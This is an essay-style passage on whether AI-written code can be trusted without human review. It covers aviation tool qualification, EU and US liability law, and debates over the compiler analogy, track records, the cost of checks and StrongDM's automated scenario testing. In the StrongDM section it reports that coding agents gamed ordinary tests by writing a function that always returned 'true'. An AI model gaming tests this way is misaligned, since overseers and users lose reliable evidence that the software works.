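
A coding agent could write flight software today without being qualified if engineers verified all of its output. They would review the code against the requirements, run tests based on those requirements, and measure which parts of the code the tests ran. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of this work. The agent would save the time spent writing the code but little of the time spent checking it.

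To skip those checks on the most critical software, the developer would have to qualify the agent at TQL-1. This requires a statement of what the tool must do, a design traceable to that statement, thorough tests of the tool's code, and strict version control. Engineers have done this for SCADE KCG, a program that turns diagrams into code, because each diagram has an exact meaning and therefore a definite correct translation. A request in ordinary English often lacks an exact meaning, as the shop's did. An agent's behaviour also comes mostly from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement.

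Varying outputs are a further obstacle, though not an absolute one. The previous standard, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic tools, but the US Federal Aviation Administration explained that outputs could vary if every variation could be shown to be correct. An agent that writes the refund function in five different ways would therefore be acceptable if all five were shown to be correct, but nobody can show this in advance for every request. Making the agent give the same answer each time wouldn't solve the problem, because that answer could still be wrong.

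New model versions make qualification even harder. When an ordinary tool changes, its developers can work out which functions are affected and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour on any task, so they can't safely skip any tests. Suppose a company wanted statistical evidence that fewer than one patch in 1,000 was faulty. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen patches and find no faults, which would take about 3,000 hours at an hour per check. It would have to start again with each new model. The company could keep an old version, but aircraft stay in service for decades and AI companies often withdraw models within a few years.

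Qualifying a checker is more realistic than qualifying the agent. If a small proof checker can establish that the agent's code meets a formal specification, engineers can qualify only the checker, at TQL-4 or TQL-5. They would still have to verify the specification and anything the proof doesn't cover.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Most software has no equivalent of DO-178C, so responsibility depends on general law. Member states of the European Union must write its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026, and the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It expressly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product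 is liable for defects in that software.

Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the firm was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A firm that checked its AI-written code thoroughly would therefore be as liable for a given defect as one that never looked, though checking leaves fewer defects to be liable for.

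The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. If an agent's faulty patch made a backup app delete a family's photographs, the family could claim for them. Only people can claim, not companies, and purely financial losses don't count. A shop in the EU that lost money through the refund fault would have to rely on its contract with whoever supplied the software. If its own staff had used the agent, that contract would be with the AI company, and such contracts commonly disclaim responsibility for the output.

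Unchecked code also puts a firm in a weaker position in court. A judge can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs, and must presume the product was defective if the firm doesn't comply. The firm has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. A firm that didn't read the code can't use this defence if an ordinary test would have found the defect.

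The firm that sells the product is liable as its manufacturer even if an agent wrote every line. Whether the agent's supplier could also be liable is less clear. The directive covers makers of defective components, but its preamble says that mere source code is information rather than a product. A coding agent is also arguably a tool used to make the product, not a component of it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

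The directive makes firms pay for harm but doesn't regulate how they develop software. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for that work. It covers most software and devices sold in the EU that connect to another device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market by that date. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

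From then on, a manufacturer must assess the security risks, release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. It must also keep a list of the product's software components and take due care with third-party ones. If an agent adds a package that nobody has looked at, the manufacturer could be in breach of this duty of care.

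The Act also requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. A firm that ships AI-written code with no security check would therefore break the law even if nobody attacked the product. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such a breach could also help an injured person's claim under the Product Liability Directive, because courts must presume a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

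The Act does not say that a human must do the testing, so a firm could argue that an agent's own tests are enough. The argument depends on whether those tests count as "effective". Regulators have good reason to doubt that they do, since much of the code that worked in SusVibes and similar benchmarks was insecure. However, manufacturers assess their own compliance for most products, and only certain important or critical products need an outside assessment. A regulator therefore might not examine the tests until something has gone wrong.

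The Act usually does not apply to an ordinary online shop, because it covers online services only where a product depends on them. If a company sold the refund function as part of an app for shops, the Act would normally apply to the app.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on product liability, so the rules come mainly from the states. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but that early ruling concerned one app and did not set a general rule for software. Contract law usually governs purely financial losses such as the shop's, and software licences often exclude or cap liability for them.

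A California law, AB 316, addresses the argument that Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm had another cause or was not foreseeable.

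## Arguments for accepting code that nobody has checked

The law settles who pays when AI-written code goes wrong, but firms still largely decide how closely to check it. Some programmers and companies argue that a growing share of this code doesn't need a human reader, though they disagree about how much other checking to keep.

### Nobody reads a compiler's output

Hardly any programmer reads the instructions that a compiler produces from a program in a language such as C. Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, proposed treating a language model as a compiler that translates English into a programming language. Erik Schluntz, a researcher at Anthropic, developed the idea in a 2025 talk, Anthropic's *Vibe coding in prod*. His argument has three premises:

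1. Programmers are right to run compiled code without reading it.
2. A coding agent does the same job as a compiler, but starts from English.
3. Agents will soon write more code than people can read.

Schluntz concludes that programmers should "forget that the code exists but not that the product exists". In *From code writers to system designers and verifiers*, Jinks sums up the method as checking what the software does instead of reviewing each line. Schluntz compares this to a chief executive who can't do the accounts but can check the figures she understands.

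The premise about volume has held up so far. Schluntz said in the talk that agents could do tasks about an hour long, and METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours.

Schluntz's main example is a 22,000-line change to Anthropic's own training software, written mostly by Claude. The team didn't read every line, but people spent days working out the requirements, designed stress tests, and gave the system inputs and outputs that a person could easily check. The software also ran offline, which limited the security risk. Schluntz advises using unread code only in parts of a program that nothing else depends on, because he knows no way to detect *tech debt* (shortcuts that make later changes harder) without reading the code.

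The weakest premise is that an agent does a compiler's job. Compilers do make mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs for differential testing of compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. For example, one version of GCC treated 1 as greater than 255.

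But Csmith could expose these bugs only because each of its test programs has exactly one correct result under the C standard, so when two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong. If two agents read the shop's request and one limits each refund while the other limits the total, both readings fit the English wording.

The programmer Alperen Keles considers the details missing from requests a bigger problem than models' mistakes. Even a model that always produced a reasonable program would have to choose error messages, security precautions and ways to handle unusual cases that the request didn't mention. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that natural language is suited to leaving things unspecified and so should not fully replace programming languages.

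A request that leaves ten yes-or-no choices open allows 1,024 (2¹⁰) different programs. If an agent has a 95% chance of making each choice as the user would have wanted, and the choices are independent, it has a 60% chance of getting all ten right. With 20 open choices, that chance falls to 36%.

Programming languages have gaps too. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, which allowed one compiler to remove a security check from Google's Native Client software. The standard lists these gaps, so programmers can look them up and Csmith can avoid them, but nobody can list everything that a sentence about refunds leaves open.

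Critics of the analogy often object instead that language models, unlike compilers, are unpredictable. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) notes that the same request can produce different code each time, and that model updates change the results. Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, replies that a compiler would be just as useful if it chose at random where in the processor to store each value. Variation does no harm if every version is correct, as under the aviation rule.

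Compilers also get more reliable in a way that users can verify. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that developers can find the faulty line in a compiler, fix it, and add a test to catch the bug if it returns. Nobody can yet do this with the numbers inside a language model. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, reported running a million tests on the compiler LLVM overnight without finding a fault. LLVM may still have had bugs of kinds that Csmith rarely triggers.

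Haldar replies in a second essay, *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and can do so here with detailed specifications, tests and feedback. This is a good defence of using agents, but Haldar is conceding that their output needs checks. The compiler argument works best when the request is nearly as exact as a program, as it was for the Bun port.

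### Thompson and the limits of reading

Reading a program's source code doesn't remove the need for trust. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described altering a C compiler in two ways. One alteration made the compiler add a secret password to Unix's login program when compiling it. The other made it put both alterations into any new copy of itself that it compiled. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong, but the secret password would still work.

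Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code unless they created all of it themselves. Since nobody creates all the code they use, a defender of unread AI code could argue that everyone already trusts software they haven't inspected, so it is inconsistent to demand that people inspect an agent's patch.

People have to trust some software, but that is a weak reason to trust just any software. Millions of people use the same few compilers, so when one user finds a fault, everyone benefits, whereas an agent's patch is new and may have only one user. People can also test a compiler for Thompson's trick. The security researcher David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the same source again, and comparing the second result with the original compiler. If the two match exactly, the trick could have survived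 only if the unrelated compiler contained it too. Thompson's lecture is therefore a better argument for limiting how much code people trust than for trusting unread patches as well.

### A good track record

In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, Willison (2026) defends trust based on experience. He says he is very confident that Claude Opus 4.5 won't do "anything stupid" on the kinds of problem he has seen it handle, such as fetching records from a database and returning them a page at a time. His reasoning assumes that the agent has done this kind of task well many times, that the next task is of the same kind, and that the agent hasn't changed.

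The hard part is deciding which past work is the same kind as the new patch. Suppose an agent has written 200 patches for a shop, somebody has checked them all, and none was faulty. If the next patch is like a random draw from the same work, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 1.5%. But if only ten of the 200 involved payments, and the next one does too, the bound from those ten is 26%. Using all 200 gives a more precise estimate, but one that is less relevant to a payments patch.

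A new model version makes the record even less relevant. New versions are usually better overall, but they can still get worse at one kind of task. A company could check for this by keeping a set of its own past tasks with hidden tests and trying each new version on them before relying on it.

Willison's comparison with another team's image-resizing service has a further weakness. If other people already use the service, its good record comes from the same code he is about to run, whereas an agent's record comes from code it wrote for other tasks. Willison seems to recognise this difference when he says he wouldn't want customer-management software unless at least two other very large companies had used it successfully for six months. Use by others is good evidence about the faults they would have run into, but weak evidence about security flaws that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

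Willison also worries about the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how NASA came to accept warning signs before the Challenger disaster in 1986. Each time an agent gets something right without supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

### People also ship defective code

Companies have always released software with bugs. If an agent's code is no worse than a person's, it seems unfair to hold it to a higher standard. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), which is critical of unreviewed code, accepts that agents' code "may very well be better" than people's. There is little fair evidence either way, as the earlier defect rates showed.

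Even if AI systems write code as well as programmers do, that only justifies checking their code as much as programmers' code. Companies often test and review a programmer's work before accepting it.

A second difficulty is the volume of code. Willison describes going from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. At one fault per 1,000 lines, a programmer who used to add a fault every five days would now add two a day. To keep the old number of faults, the rate would have to fall to one per 10,000 lines. The reply is that more code also brings more benefits, and that some of it could do little harm if it failed. Willison had Claude build a timer for cooking two particular Christmas recipes at once, which he would never have bothered to write himself.

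Faults in AI-written code may also occur together. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of the same refund fault. If the faults are independent, about ten shops will have it. If they all depend on one tendency of a popular model, there is a 99% chance that no shop has it and a 1% chance that every shop does. The expected number is ten either way, but in the second case a thief who discovers the fault could rob all 1,000 shops. No measurement shows how strongly faults correlate across companies, though the AI-agent repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to expect that they do to some degree.

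Finally, unread code has no author who understands it. *Build to Last* (2025), an essay from the teaching organisation fast.ai, expresses concern that developers are abandoning the practices that lead to understanding. *I still care about the code* (2025) asks readers to imagine being on call and responsible for fixing the software if it fails. Stanford Law School's main fear is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

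Defenders can reply that human authors also forget their code or change jobs, and that an agent is always available to explain it. Patel and colleagues' experiment supports part of this reply, because models could usually avoid a defect once they knew about it. The author's absence may therefore matter less for repairing a known fault than for noticing one. For example, nobody at the shop is likely to ask the agent about repeated refunds until the money is missing.

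### Checking can cost more than it saves

Checking takes time even for people who never read the code. ezyang (2026) reports that in projects where he doesn't look at the code, he spends most of his time finding out whether it works and telling the model what is wrong. If most patches are sound and most faults do little harm, skipping the checks and fixing problems as they appear could take less time.

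The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile follows from comparing expected costs, where *p* is the chance of a harmful fault, *d* the chance of finding it, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the check. Ignoring repairs,

expected cost without the check = *pL*

expected cost with the check = *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives *pdL* − *c*, so the check pays when *pdL* > *c*.

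If *p* = 0.3, *d* = 0.6 and *c* = £60, the check saves money on average when *L* is more than £60 ÷ 0.18, or about £333. At that loss, the expected cost is £100 without the check (0.3 × £333) and the same with it (£60 for the check plus an expected £40 from faults it misses).

Suppose a throwaway script renames holiday photographs, there are backups, and the worst outcome is £50 of wasted time. Skipping the check is sensible because it costs £60 and saves £9 on average. But if the fault in the refund function loses the shop £50 a day and nobody notices for 100 days, the total loss is £5,000. The check then saves £900 on average and still leaves an expected loss of £600. A second check would also be worth paying for, provided it can find faults that the first one misses.

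The shop could instead reduce *L* by adding up the refunds on every payment each night and *rolling back* (returning to the previous version of the code) if any total is too high. The fault would then cost £50 for one day, plus perhaps £100 to correct the accounts. The £60 check would save only £27, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

A dishonest customer could take far more than £50 in one day, so the shop might also restrict the program's permissions. If the program can't pay out more than £200 a day without a person's approval, the loss is at most £300, including the same £100 for corrections, and the check saves at most £54. Honest customers may then have to wait for their refunds on busy days. The shop is also still checking something, since somebody had to know to add up the refunds each night. Rollback can't undo every kind of harm. Moltbook fixed its code within hours, but that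 couldn't make the exposed email addresses private again.

The argument's weakest premise is that people know *L*. They tend to imagine the usual loss, but the rule uses the average. If a script has a 99% chance of losing £50 when it fails and a 1% chance of losing £50,000, perhaps because it contains the password to a company account, the average loss is about £550. The check now saves £99 on average and is worth making. Willison tells beginners to look for such risks, including passwords, private data and paid services without a spending limit.

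### Automated checks instead of human readers

StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can use a company's systems, has gone further than most companies in replacing people who read code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how McCarthy and two colleagues started an AI team there in July 2025. The team's rules barred people from writing or reviewing code.

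The argument for accepting unchecked code assumes that users care about what software does, that automated tests can measure this well enough, and that these tests can cover far more cases than a person could. If so, nobody needs to read the code. According to StrongDM's *Techniques*, the company's team treats code like the numbers inside an AI model and judges it only by its outward behaviour.

Ordinary tests weren't enough. McCarthy says the agents exploited them, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios describing what a user would do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code base. An AI model judges the results, and the team calculates what it calls *satisfaction*:

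satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs through the scenarios.

The team also built what it calls a Digital Twin Universe, a set of working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes visiting the team in October 2025, when it already had demonstrations of the whole system. He compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective. Agents built the imitations largely from the services' public documentation. The team aimed to make the imitations fully compatible with popular programs written for the real services, which gave it a partly independent way to check them.

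Willison has also called the two rules "clear insanity" and "wildly irresponsible" for a security company, which is why he wanted to know how the approach could work. He doubts that many businesses could afford it. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, which Willison calculates as $20,000 per engineer per month.

Stanford Law School objects that the same kind of technology writes and judges the code, so both steps may have the same blind spots. It adds that there is no standard for how high a satisfaction score should be, and that buyers have no established way to ask whether a supplier's coding and testing agents make the same mistakes.

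This objection is weaker if people decide what each scenario should achieve, because those expectations then come from outside the model. However, McCarthy's account includes a picture of an interface for "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models drafted at least some of them. Even with good scenarios, the judge can miss failures. If 96% of runs would satisfy the user, and the judge passes all of those and half of the rest, the score is 98% and the measured failure rate is 2% instead of 4%.

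A satisfaction score is also a poor measure of security, because attackers look for the cases that fail. McCarthy's account gives no defect rate and no comparison with reviewed code, so it shows that a team can build software this way but not how safe the result is.

Some readers questioned the team's motives. In *Building Attractor*, a forum discussion, one person complained that companies invite bloggers to get favourable coverage. A member of the team replied that the team wasn't selling a product and that the company had agreed the month before to be acquired.

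### Willison's distinction

Willison distinguishes vibe coding from responsible development, but he doesn't object to vibe coding for low-stakes work and has published more than 80 experiments made that way. He thinks people can vibe code a personal tool if its bugs would hurt only themselves, but that vibe coding for other people is "grossly irresponsible". Under the cost rule, people who write tools only for themselves bear all of *L*, so they have good reason to take it seriously.

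In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) proposed that name for the responsible approach, before he adopted "agentic engineering". He has agents write each test before the code, then start the program and try it, because a web server can fail to start even when every test passes. He also built Showboat, a tool that agents use to record the commands they tried and their output.

By May 2026 Willison found the two approaches "starting to overlap" in his own work. Asking whether anybody read the code is no longer enough to tell them apart, as StrongDM's method shows. The method is vibe coding by Willison's definition, yet the team tests its software far more than a programmer who reads a patch and runs it once. The shop's owner would also be vibe coding if she accepted the refund patch after trying a single £120 request, but she would have run only one test, with other people's money at stake.
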